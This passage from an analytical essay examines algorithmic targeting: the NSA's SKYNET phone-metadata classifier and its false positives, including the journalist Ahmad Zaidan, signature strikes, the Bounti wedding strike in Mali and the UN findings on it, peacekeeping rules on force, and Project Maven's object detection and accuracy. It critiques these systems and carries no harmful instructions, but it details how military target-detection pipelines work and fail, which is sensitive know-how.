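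With 80 features and only six phones to learn from, it is also easy to mistake coincidences for patterns. If each feature split Pakistan's phones into two equal halves, such as those with more or fewer night calls than the median, six phones picked at random would all fall in the same half once in 32 tries. On average, they would match on two or three of the 80 features by chance. Testing on the held-out seventh phone catches some of these coincidences, because that phone may not match the other six. But the analysts compared at least six variants of their methods on the same seven phones, and the variant that does best on so few cases will usually look better than it is.

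The extra training phones helped less clearly than the headline suggests. The NSA also ranked each held-out courier against the random phones and took the reciprocal of its rank, so that first place counted as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the extra phones were added, so by this measure the forest got worse. Both averages are below 1/7, which means that none of the seven couriers ranked first in either test. The analysts had also chosen the extra phones partly for their travel patterns. A forest trained on such examples will find people who travel as analysts expect couriers to travel, even if real couriers travel differently.

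### The journalist who scored highest

When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million phones, the top-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide with his photograph includes his number on a terrorism watch list, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he "works for Al Jazeera".

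Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden more than once and had spent years reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. He travelled back and forth across Pakistan to meet people in hiding or people who knew them, so his phone would leave a trail much like a courier's. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that the government was treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

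Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so SKYNET did not create the label. The watch-list database held over a million names, and the slides contain no evidence for his inclusion. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. Letters that American forces took from bin Laden's house suggest that bin Laden treated Zaidan as a reporter rather than a subordinate. In August 2010 bin Laden told deputies to obtain Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary and warned them not to get involved in how Zaidan made it.

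The analysts presented Zaidan's high score as a finding, but its match with his watch-list entry confirms little if both have the same cause. Someone may have put him on the list because he met al-Qaeda's leaders, and the random forest scored him highly because he travelled like someone who meets them. Checking his contacts, as the second presentation recommends for suspicious travellers, would have counted against him for the same reason.

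The same problem affects the NSA's main evidence that SKYNET worked outside the test. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, as were 6 of the top 100. Random picks would have included an average of 0.64 and 0.13 such phones, so SKYNET did more than 30 times better than chance. But being under surveillance is only weak evidence that a phone's user was a militant. The random rate implies that the NSA was already watching about one phone in 780, or some 70,000 if that rate held across the 55 million. The visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person identified only as "Sikh Extremist".

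### Innocent routines and changed habits

Many people besides reporters travel and use their phones as couriers do. A long-distance driver sleeps in different cities, a trader may visit the same two markets every week, and someone short of money may change SIM cards for cheaper calls and wait for others to ring. In a country the size of Pakistan, many thousands of people will combine several of these habits. They have no reason to change them, because they do not know they are being scored.

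Insurgents have a reason to adapt. Bin Laden warned in May 2010, two years before the date on the slides, that journalists might be under surveillance "either on ground or by satellite" and that someone could hide a tracking chip in their belongings. A courier with the same worries can leave his phone at home, lend it to a cousin or take another route. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed research on software for predicting terrorism and listed "recursive" problems alongside practical and statistical ones. Adaptation is a recursive problem because the prediction changes the behaviour it relies on.

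SKYNET treated swapping SIMs and switching a phone off as suspicious, so a courier who did either to avoid detection might have raised his score. The safest course would have been to keep a phone that stayed in one place and showed no unusual activity. If half of the 100 imagined couriers did that, the best version of the forest would find about 25 instead of 50, while still falsely flagging 4,400 civilians. Precision would drop from 1.1% to about 0.6%. The NSA could retrain the forest on the new habits, but only after identifying couriers who had adopted them, and it had originally identified only seven couriers.

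### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to review the slides. He said the NSA's assessment of the model was "completely bullshit" if the agency had tested it on the same records it had used for training. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* and other outlets repeated the remark. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported the figure of 99,000 false alarms, which became the best-known number about the program, although the NSA's later version had a much lower false-alarm rate.

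The slides show that the analysts held out each courier's phone before testing on it, which partly answers Ball's charge. They also trained the forest on 100,000 random phones and tested it on 100,000, but the slides do not establish whether these were the same phones. If they were, the forest had already been trained to treat those phones as harmless, and it would raise more false alarms among new ones. In a milder criticism that holds either way, Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

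Defenders replied that Ball was judging the program by a purpose it may never have had. The slides describe a ranking of phones for analysts to look into, and Nextgov compared it to the software that companies use to find likely customers. A precision of 1% can be useful for that purpose. If there were again 100 couriers, an analyst working down the list would check about 89 phones for each courier found, compared with 550,000 if he picked phones at random. In the second presentation, a "human in the loop" evaluates the results and sets priorities, and analysts are told to look for travelling companions, shared handsets and meetings at the destination. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such an algorithm more likely had an advisory role, with people making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

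No public document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites the journalist Martin Robbins, who questioned in The Guardian whether anyone had used the program's output for targeting. The article calls it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reported from other leaked documents that the United States often identified drone targets partly through metadata and phone tracking. A mistaken score could therefore still have contributed to a targeting decision as background intelligence.

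Just Security also warns that relying on metadata could mean judging people by whom they resemble rather than by evidence of what they do. This is a problem even when SKYNET correctly identifies a courier. Under the Red Cross test, a courier who delivers orders for a particular attack may be taking a direct part in the fighting, while one who carries family letters probably isn't, but the two would look identical in their phone metadata.

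Zaidan sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five aerial attacks in Syria. They claimed that both were on the "Kill List" of people the United States had approved for lethal strikes. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claim. It let him rely on the leaked slides, over the government's objection, but found no plausible link between a SKYNET list and the Kill List. He had not alleged that a drone had ever struck anyone SKYNET had listed. The judge ruled on what Zaidan could plead without access to secret files, so the decision does not establish that no link existed. Kareem's claim went further, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021 because he lacked standing, according to *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (Klehm, 2021). By then Al Jazeera had moved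 Zaidan from Islamabad to its headquarters in Qatar, Courthouse News reported.

### Signature strikes and the unidentified dead

In "signature strikes", American drone crews fired at unidentified people whose behaviour matched a pattern that the government associated with militants. The patterns could be loose. State Department officials complained that the CIA seemed to take any "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams (2012) quoted. SKYNET also looked for patterns of behaviour. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in The Jordan Times, argues that software flags almost certainly prompted signature strikes in Yemen, but it offers no document to prove this.

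After a signature strike, it is hard to check whether the pattern picked out the right people, because they were targeted without being identified by name. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. One official quoted in that report, and again by The Intercept (2014), complained that "they count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are". ProPublica noted that, according to the Times, this counting method had allowed John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, to claim in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year.

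The government disputed this account. In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2016) stated that it did not consider all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. It also reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria since 2009 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants (as summarised by the American Society of International Law). On those figures, non-combatants made up between 2% and 5% of the dead. ODNI acknowledged that its figures differed from those of non-governmental organisations, but it gave no dates or places, so outsiders could not compare the figures strike by strike. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American strikes in Pakistan, used independent data instead, partly because the person who wrote the drone policy it examined had said that the official figures undercounted civilians.

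ODNI denied that officials automatically counted unidentified men as combatants, but it did not say how much evidence they needed to do so. If they needed little, their records could not expose a false positive. Suppose a strike kills four insurgents and six farmers who are never identified. An official who counts unidentified men as militants will record ten militants, just as he would if the men had been chosen at random, and a targeting method with a precision of 40% will appear to have made no mistakes.

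Soon after the slides appeared, the blog emptywheel connected this problem to SKYNET, arguing that Zaidan's case showed why the intelligence agencies should have to account for the unknown men killed by drones. Zaidan was alive to deny the label and had colleagues who could vouch for him. A dead man with the same score and no public profile would probably have been recorded as a militant. If analysts later drew training examples from those records, they would have trained the next model on his phone data as an example of an insurgent's.

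## Mali: the Bounti strike and the position of UN peacekeepers

On 3 January 2021, two French jets bombed a group of men near Bounti, a village in central Mali. France said it had hit about 30 terrorists, while villagers said the men were guests at a wedding. After American strikes in Pakistan, often nobody could find out who the dead were, but Mali hosted a UN peacekeeping mission, MINUSMA, whose human rights staff could interview survivors and visit the site.

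There is no evidence that AI played any part in the strike. But a classifier trained on drone video would have to work from the same footage of men, motorcycles and trees that the French crew watched.

### Ninety minutes of drone video

France had about 5,100 soldiers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where they fought jihadist groups alongside local armies under Operation Barkhane. Roadside bombs had killed five of them in the week before the strike. A joint operation called Eclipse had just begun, and Katiba Serma, an insurgent group affiliated with al-Qaeda, was active around Bounti.

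B2's *Airstrike in Bounti. No collateral damage say Malians and French* sets out the two governments' accounts. According to the French military, the strike followed several days of intelligence work. A Reaper drone detected two people on a motorcycle, who joined about 40 adult men in an isolated, partly wooded spot more than a kilometre from Bounti's first houses. After watching the area for more than an hour and a half, the French ruled out the presence of women and children. They concluded from the men's behaviour, the equipment they identified and other intelligence that this was an "armed terrorist group". Jets dropped three bombs at 3 p.m.

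In the slightly different Malian version, about 50 people began to gather at around 11 a.m., and by 1 p.m. they were "dressed the same" and had formed three groups. An armed motorcyclist joined them, then a pickup truck. Mali's defence ministry also described the target as a column of jihadists whom the forces had followed from their hideout, which is hard to reconcile with people gathering at the site over several hours.

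Neither government explained which behaviour or equipment marked the men as fighters, or what the other intelligence was. In Bellingcat's *France Targeted ‘Terrorists’ with a US-Made Bomb in Mali* (2022), an international lawyer and a team of investigators both thought this appeared to be a signature strike on unidentified men. That is a reasonable reading of the public statements, but the undisclosed intelligence might have been about specific people.

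### What the UN investigators found

MINUSMA's *Rapport sur l’incident de Bounty du 3 janvier 2021* (2021) is based on an investigation by fifteen human rights officers and two forensic police experts from 4 January to 20 February. They interviewed at least 115 people individually, including seven of the wounded, spoke to about 200 more in groups and made over 100 telephone calls. They moved some witnesses to other towns for safety and checked each account against other sources. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is normal for UN fact-finding but lower than a criminal court's.

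UN investigators concluded that about a hundred civilians had gathered to celebrate a wedding. The religious ceremony had taken place the evening before in the bride's village, seven kilometres away. The bombs immediately killed 19 people: 16 civilians and three suspected members of Katiba Serma. Three more civilians died on the way to treatment, one of them after militiamen delayed a Médecins Sans Frontières vehicle for hours. These deaths make up the widely reported toll of 22, including 19 civilians. All the dead and wounded were men aged 23 to 71.

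Most of the signs that the two governments described had an ordinary explanation:

| French or Malian account | UN finding |
|---|---|
| There were no women or children | By local custom the sexes celebrated apart, and the women, girls and small children were cooking at nearby farm hamlets |
| Dozens of men met in an isolated, partly wooded place | The groom's relatives had suggested it because it suited the weather and the number of guests |
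| The men formed separate groups | Men and teenage boys sat in seven groups, according to age and friendship |
| Nothing suggested a festive gathering | There was no music or dancing |
| An armed man arrived by motorcycle | Five armed men, at least one with a visible weapon, had come on three motorcycles that morning, and two left before the strike |

The UN count of about a hundred people is at least twice what the French and Malians reported. The difference is unexplained, but trees may have hidden some of the guests, or the drone may have watched only some of the groups. It is also unclear whether the motorcycle the drone followed was one of the three that arrived in the morning.

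If the French watched for about 90 minutes, they began at roughly 1:30 p.m., when the men on the site started to pray together and hours after the first guests had arrived. Some guests were walking to and from houses ten minutes away, so a crew that followed one of them might have connected the gathering to the village. But a longer watch doesn't guarantee that a crew will recognize civilians. The American strike in Kabul that August killed civilians after hours of drone surveillance.

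The forensic experts found a small teapot, flip-flops and a mobile phone, but no weapons, cartridge cases or burnt motorcycles. The absence of weapons is weak evidence on its own, because by the time the team reached the site, 22 days after the strike, villagers had buried the dead there and French soldiers had visited on 8 January. The main findings depend on witness accounts.

The investigators applied the Red Cross's legal test of a continuous combat function. In their view, a gathering of only adult men in an insurgent area was useful context but far from enough to show who belonged to an armed group. Nobody had alleged that the men were fighting or preparing to fight when the bombs fell.

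The wrong label also meant that the rule against excessive civilian harm had no effect. The French believed that everyone present was a lawful target, so they saw no civilian deaths to weigh.

### Why France rejected the findings

Nine days after the strike, Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been no wedding or festive gathering. She linked the allegations to an information war and to jihadist demands for France to leave the Sahel, according to the hearing's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2021).

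When the UN published its report, France's Ministère des Armées replied in *Frappes du 3 janvier au Mali* that the only concrete evidence was anonymous local testimony. It argued that readers could not tell honest witnesses from jihadist sympathisers or people whom jihadists had threatened. It added that early witnesses had contradicted each other and that some had described a helicopter, although none had been in action there that day. The ministry also said that the targeting process had met NATO standards, and pointed out that the UN itself had found no women or children among the victims.

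The worry about intimidation is serious because insurgents operate in the district, and the investigators acknowledged the risk of manipulation. But a campaign to protect Katiba Serma would probably not have told the UN that five of the group's members were at the wedding. Eight survivors did tell reporters that there had been no jihadists and no weapons, in a joint investigation published as The New Humanitarian's *Uncovering the civilian toll of France's anti-jihadist war in Mali* and Der Spiegel's *France's War in West Africa*. The UN team evidently did not accept whatever villagers told it, and it also discarded the early rumours of dead women and children.

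France had the best evidence about the strike but would not release it. MINUSMA asked for details, exchanged diplomatic notes and held two meetings with French officials, but received none of the intelligence France had used to identify the group. Der Spiegel reported that François Lecointre, the head of the French armed forces, said the drone footage would clear his soldiers, but that the army kept it secret. He also called the UN report an attack on the legitimacy of French operations, according to AFP's *French army chief slams UN 'bias' in report on Mali strike* (2021).

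France refused to open an investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Lessons for French Forces in Mali* (2021) argued that a European Court of Human Rights ruling that February should have reminded France of its duty to investigate. Outsiders had some reason not to rely on French assurances. According to IJ4EU's *Europe's Quicksand War*, an internal document showed that French soldiers had shot a motorcyclist in May 2020 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber, and that France had secretly paid his surviving relatives.

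The public evidence that a wedding took place is much stronger than the evidence for France's denial. The status of the three suspected insurgents is less certain, because it also rests on witness accounts and because membership of Katiba Serma doesn't by itself prove that they had a combat role.

### The same signs in a classifier

A computer vision system could have correctly detected every object at Bounti and still misclassified the people there. It might have counted the men, found the motorcycle and recognised the gun, but these detections would not show whether the man sitting next to the gunman was a fellow fighter or a civilian wedding guest. As with the hamlet ratings in Vietnam, the label covered a whole group. One villager blamed the strike on the presence of "that man who had his weapon".

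Three of the signs, "no women", "no children" and "only adult men", also all followed from the custom of men celebrating apart from women and children. A program that treated them as separate evidence would count one fact three times, as the hamlet ratings could.

Better training data would help only if it included many innocent gatherings of men from the same region. A force that points its drones at suspected insurgents will collect little labelled footage of weddings. Even the label for the Bounti footage is in dispute. It would be labelled an armed group according to French records and a wedding party according to UN records, and engineers could not resolve that disagreement by improving the model.

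### What a wrong label costs a peace operation

UN peacekeeping depends on the consent of the main parties, on impartiality, and on using force only in self-defence or to carry out the mandate. A counterinsurgency force that kills civilians by mistake can stay as long as the government wants it, but peacekeepers need wider acceptance. The UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations' *Use of Force by Military Components in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2017) tells commanders to consider how any use of force will affect national and local consent, public perceptions and the safety of their own personnel. Losing consent can end a mission. In June 2023, Mali's military government demanded that MINUSMA leave, and the mission closed at the end of that year. The dispute went far beyond the Bounti strike, which the peacekeepers had not carried out.

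One force's mistakes can damage a mission that works beside it. The Ministère des Armées defended the strike partly by saying that MINUSMA had shared in and approved the plan for Operation Eclipse. Approving an overall plan is different from approving a target, but villagers could easily miss the distinction. They would have seen one foreign force bomb the wedding and another arrive three weeks later, under military air cover, to ask about it. Similarly, the International Peace Institute (2020) warned that close association with a host state can make peacekeepers seem less impartial and expose civilians to abuse by the forces the peacekeepers support.

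Witnesses at Bounti had reasons not to talk to anyone who questioned them. Malian gendarmes arrested one of the wounded and the person accompanying him on 15 January. A prosecutor freed them on 3 February because there was no serious indication that they belonged to a terrorist group. When such witnesses stop talking to a mission, it learns less about abuses and gets fewer warnings of attacks on villages or on its own patrols.

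In Iraq, Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces killed civilians. That finding is about the side that did the killing, so it doesn't show whether Malians would stop talking to peacekeepers after a French strike. Peacekeepers were in danger either way. In the last four months of 2020, insurgents around Bounti attacked French, Malian and UN forces with roadside bombs, one of which wounded a peacekeeper.

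### When peacekeepers may fire

The Security Council's mandate and the mission's own rules of engagement determine when UN troops may use force, which can include protecting civilians. The UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations says the purpose of force is to "influence and deter, not necessarily to defeat" those who threaten people. Troops should normally begin with a visible presence and spoken commands, then use non-deadly means such as smoke or tear gas where their rules authorise them. Deadly force is a last resort against a hostile act, or a hostile intent, likely to cause death or serious injury. Troops may skip the earlier steps only if an attack is so sudden that a moment's delay could lead to death or serious injury.

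A counterinsurgency force may attack a fighter because of his role, but the ordinary rules for peacekeepers depend on what he is doing or about to do. Under those rules, forty men sitting under trees, one of them with a gun, would have justified closer observation or a patrol. Software that scores people by affiliation is therefore less useful to peacekeepers than software that detects an attack in preparation.

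Holding fire can also be a mistake. The guidelines came after reviews that found both excessive force and reluctance to use force when it was needed. If peacekeepers mistake an approaching armed group for traders, the group may kill the villagers the peacekeepers were sent to protect. A high threshold for alerts makes this mistake more likely.

Some peacekeeping missions have become more like counterinsurgency. In 2013 the Security Council created a brigade in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to carry out offensive operations against armed groups. *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping* takes such precedents to mean that the UN may designate targets among groups that attack civilians and peacekeepers, while still letting those groups join peace talks. In that case, a list of members matters as much to the UN as to any army, and a wrong entry might lead to the death of someone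 the UN's mediators need.

### Surveillance and shared intelligence

For decades the UN avoided the word "intelligence" because it suggested spying on member states. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019) accepts intelligence work but limits it to three purposes: understanding the situation, keeping UN personnel safe and informing work to protect civilians. It prohibits clandestine collection, which it defines as activity that a mission conceals because it is illicit or breaches the UN's rules. Under this definition, a drone that villagers cannot see is not automatically clandestine. Missions must also respect privacy and take particular care not to expose their sources to harm.

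The policy requires missions to be fully independent of any national intelligence system. The UN owns the video from drones that member states or companies operate for it, and agreements must govern how that video is stored and shared. A supplier could not simply use the footage to train targeting software for another customer. The policy also calls for analysts who know local languages and cultures. At Bounti, such analysts might have recognised the separation of men and women as a wedding custom.

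Missions may receive intelligence from states and may share some of their own, including with the host government, under set conditions. The head of mission is ultimately responsible for what the mission shares, which matters because an army can base attacks on information that peacekeepers gathered to protect people. Mali's army was a risky recipient because, IJ4EU reported, it killed more civilians in 2020 than all the country's jihadist groups together.

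The main safeguard is the UN's Human Rights Due Diligence Policy, published in 2013. The UN Mine Action Service still lists it in an index of guidance with entries up to 2025. Before supporting non-UN forces, a mission must assess the risk that they will commit grave violations. If there are substantial grounds to believe the risk is real and the authorities fail to reduce it, the mission must withhold support. If violations occur later, the mission must press the authorities to stop them and, if that fails, suspend its support.

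The International Peace Institute cautioned that such tools may be insufficient when a host state's forces are unreliable. They also address a different danger from the one at Bounti, because the policy assesses the conduct of the force that receives support. Even a disciplined force with a good record can bomb a wedding if it trusts a label that wrongly identifies the guests as insurgents. To prevent that, the mission would have to share its doubts along with the information and find out afterwards how the recipient used it.

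### Drones and AI in UN missions

UN missions have flown unarmed surveillance drones since December 2013, when the mission in the Congo launched its first. Drones let a mission look for armed groups near villages and check a road before a convoy uses it. The UN's 2021 strategy for digital technology in peacekeeping emphasised better awareness of threats, the safety of peacekeepers and the protection of civilians.

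There is little public evidence of how UN peacekeeping missions used AI in 2025 and 2026, and not enough to establish whether any of them used it to choose targets. Training material from April 2026 still reproduced the 2019 policy of the UN Department of Peace Operations, whose limits apply to intelligence work whatever tools the analysts use. Software that searches drone video for burning houses, or for vehicles gathering near a camp for displaced people, fits the policy's purposes of warning and protection. The policy does not list nominating individuals for attack as a purpose, although its phrase "operations related to the protection of civilians" is broad enough to cover an offensive against a militia.

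Software might report 40 men and several motorcycles near a village where a wedding is taking place. A UN commander can send a patrol to speak to the men, and the patrol will learn that they are wedding guests. If the mission passes the same alert to an army with aircraft overhead, the army may bomb the men before anyone checks whether they are insurgents.

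## Project Maven: object detection in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Since December 2017, American forces in war zones have used object detection, the technique that lets software pick out men and motorcycles in drone video. The software came out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense launched in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Most of the public detail comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson based on hundreds of interviews. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) points out that the program's budget is classified and that reporters cannot obtain its records through freedom of information requests. He adds that some of Manson's military sources may have given her a curated view.

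Officials presented Maven as a tool for sorting footage. But according to Manson's book extract *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, intended from the outset to use it for targeting. He also insisted on using barely tested versions in live wars, arguing that they would not improve anywhere else.

### How software finds a person in a video

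An object detector has to locate things as well as classify them. To prepare its training data, people draw a rectangle around every object of interest in still frames and give each object a class, such as "person" or "vehicle". A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. During training, the detector draws its own rectangles, and a program measures how far they differ from the human ones and adjusts the detector to reduce the difference.

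For each new frame, the trained detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, so a further step usually keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the rest. Operators see only boxes that score above a threshold, and lowering it shows them more real people but also more bushes and rocks mislabelled as people. A score of 0.95 for "person" means the patch of image closely matches the people in the training frames, but it doesn't indicate which side the person is on.

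The first version of Maven treated each frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that flickering markers distracted operators as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a man in 90% of frames will miss him in three frames every second. Tracking software fills short gaps by predicting where each marker will move and matching it to a similar one in the next frame. When two men cross paths or a motorcycle passes under trees, the tracker can attach the earlier movements of one person or vehicle to another.

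### The Maven Smart System

At first, units displayed the detections in the software they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a shared platform. The data company Palantir, which took over as Maven's main partner after Google left, built the version that became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

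Possible targets appear on the screen in yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without changing programs. Large language models now help users query the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Manson told Hendrix that, when she studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision cycle that had involved a human. Computers were replacing people at three and reducing the human role to supervision at another, although a commander still made the final decision to strike.

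Combining sources can correct mistakes, for example when radar shows that a "vehicle" in a blurred image has never moved and may be a rock. It can also make weak evidence look stronger. If an intercept places a suspect's phone within 300 metres of a road, every car on that stretch fits. But when the map shows the phone next to a yellow box marking one car, an officer may take them for two pieces of evidence about that car.

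### A detected vehicle and an inferred insurgent

Annotators can label only what they can see, and membership of an armed group is not visible in an image. In a war between armies, the type of object often largely determines whether a force may attack it. A tank, for example, is a military object wherever it is parked. Maven had its breakthrough in such a war, in Ukraine, where in 2022 an American corps used it to pass on as many as 267 possible Russian targets in one day. Insurgents, however, use the same pickups and motorcycles as their civilian neighbours, so even a detector that recognises every vehicle perfectly cannot tell the two groups apart.

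Someone has to infer the rest from the place, the time, people's behaviour and other intelligence. The display can make this harder. In Somalia, the Maven team had to choose between outlining people and marking them with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

A detector's accuracy figures don't include mistakes in inferring who is inside the vehicles it detects. Suppose the software correctly boxes 100 vehicles near a village, and an officer decides that ten of them carry insurgents. If five of the ten actually carry farm workers, the detector has a precision of 100%, but the officer's target list has a precision of 50%. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett similarly point out in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that a strike counts as precise if it hits the intended target, even when the attacker has misidentified that target.

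### Why detectors fail in new places

The first difficulty with aerial images is that people and weapons can take up very few pixels. The Pentagon's Gorgon Stare camera, which flew over Iraq and Afghanistan on large drones, could film an entire city from 7,000 metres, with each pixel covering about 15 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, a man's shoulders would span three or four pixels from directly above, and the barrel of his rifle would be a fraction of a pixel wide. Cameras that zoom in show far more detail but cover only a small area.

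*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 150 papers, lists other obstacles. From overhead, a person appears as mostly head and shoulders, a view that is rare in ordinary photographs. Haze, rain, turbulent air and the aircraft's motion blur the picture, and trees hide part of the body. Two standard detectors scored 30% and 50% lower on aerial images than on the ground-level photographs that developers usually test them on.

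A detector also learns the background in its training images. Maven models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. Early versions labelled clouds over Somalia as school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people. In Ukraine, snow caused errors, as did tanks that had lost their turrets.

Retraining on new images from the same place can reverse much of this decline. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes American staff in 2022 collecting satellite pictures of Russian tank columns and asking technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts how soldiers who noticed the software getting worse as the weather changed worked with the developers to improve it. But someone has to notice the decline first,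 and a force that has just arrived in an insurgent area may learn of an error only after acting on it. Such a force also has few local images for retraining, whereas a Russian column on an open road gives engineers plenty of tanks to label.

### A test on 3,316 military frames

Eight European research institutes and defence companies took detectors trained on civilian images and ran them on 3,316 frames of military video from France and Norway (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The test had two classes, "person" and "vehicle". Tanks, armoured carriers, vans and family cars all counted as vehicles, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing a tank from a car. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human would still have to judge whether anything the models found was a threat.

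They measured average precision, which depends on both the positions and the labels of the boxes. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the human-drawn box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. The tester ranks all the predicted boxes by confidence, works down the list, and at each correct box records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of these values over all the real objects, with a zero for each object the detector never found.

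Suppose the images contain four people, and the detector returns five boxes, of which only the first and third are correct. The recorded precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the two people it missed count as zero:

average precision = (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 42%

The best model in the European test scored 29.3% on a measure that accounts for false alarms, missed objects and poor ranking, so the score isn't simply the share of its boxes that were right. On aerial video, the best model without extra training scored 18.7%. Training it further on drone footage of Chinese cities raised its aerial score to 25.8% but cut its score on ground-level video from 29.7% to 21.9%. Another model scored slightly higher on aerial video, at 27.1%.

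Small objects (those covering fewer than 32 by 32 pixels) were the hardest to detect. On a stricter measure that averages results over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, no model reached 10% for small objects filmed from the air. For people who covered at least 96 by 96 pixels, every model scored at least 58% before the extra training.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. If a person is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, a box that is 4 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.43 and counts as wrong. The same 4-pixel error on a person ten times larger leaves an overlap of 0.92. An operator would probably still spot the small person. Some models also lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in battle.

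The aerial part of the test was also narrow, with 654 frames from 13 videos, all filmed at one French military site. The scores are best read as evidence of how a detector performs in surroundings its training images did not cover. They do not estimate Maven's accuracy, because Maven's developers train on military drone footage. Liezenga and colleagues did not test newer models that combine vision and language, but they suggest doing so in future work.

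### Maven's reported accuracy

In January 2018, shortly after the first deployment, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that, after about a week in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. According to Kraus's review of Manson's later account, the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures may be right, because they come from different places and may measure different things. An "accuracy" of 80% could mean that the software correctly classified 80% of the objects it boxed, or that it found 80% of the objects present, and neither of these rates determines the other.

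In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures come from one unit using an earlier version, and tanks are much easier to classify than insurgents. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths, gives the same figure of below 30% for changeable desert conditions such as those in western Iraq.

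Newer official figures are mostly about speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models to 5,000. Probasco reports that about 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Neither comparison includes the share of targets misidentified.

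*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, or 1,000 over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. If that area held 1,000 real targets and the software found them all, half of its detections would be correct. With only 100 real targets, as a quiet insurgent district might have, the share would drop to 9%.

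Maven's supporters point to cases in which it detected what people had missed. Just before an American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. This is the clearest example of how a detector could save a civilian, but it comes from a single clip and does not account for false alarms.

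An American strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which Maven was not used, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if resistance to the project had not delayed its use on drone video. A detector might have revealed the children near the car sooner. But the crew had already found the car and wrongly concluded that it carried a bomb, and a detector that correctly labelled it "vehicle" would not have changed that conclusion.

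### Barisha, October 2019

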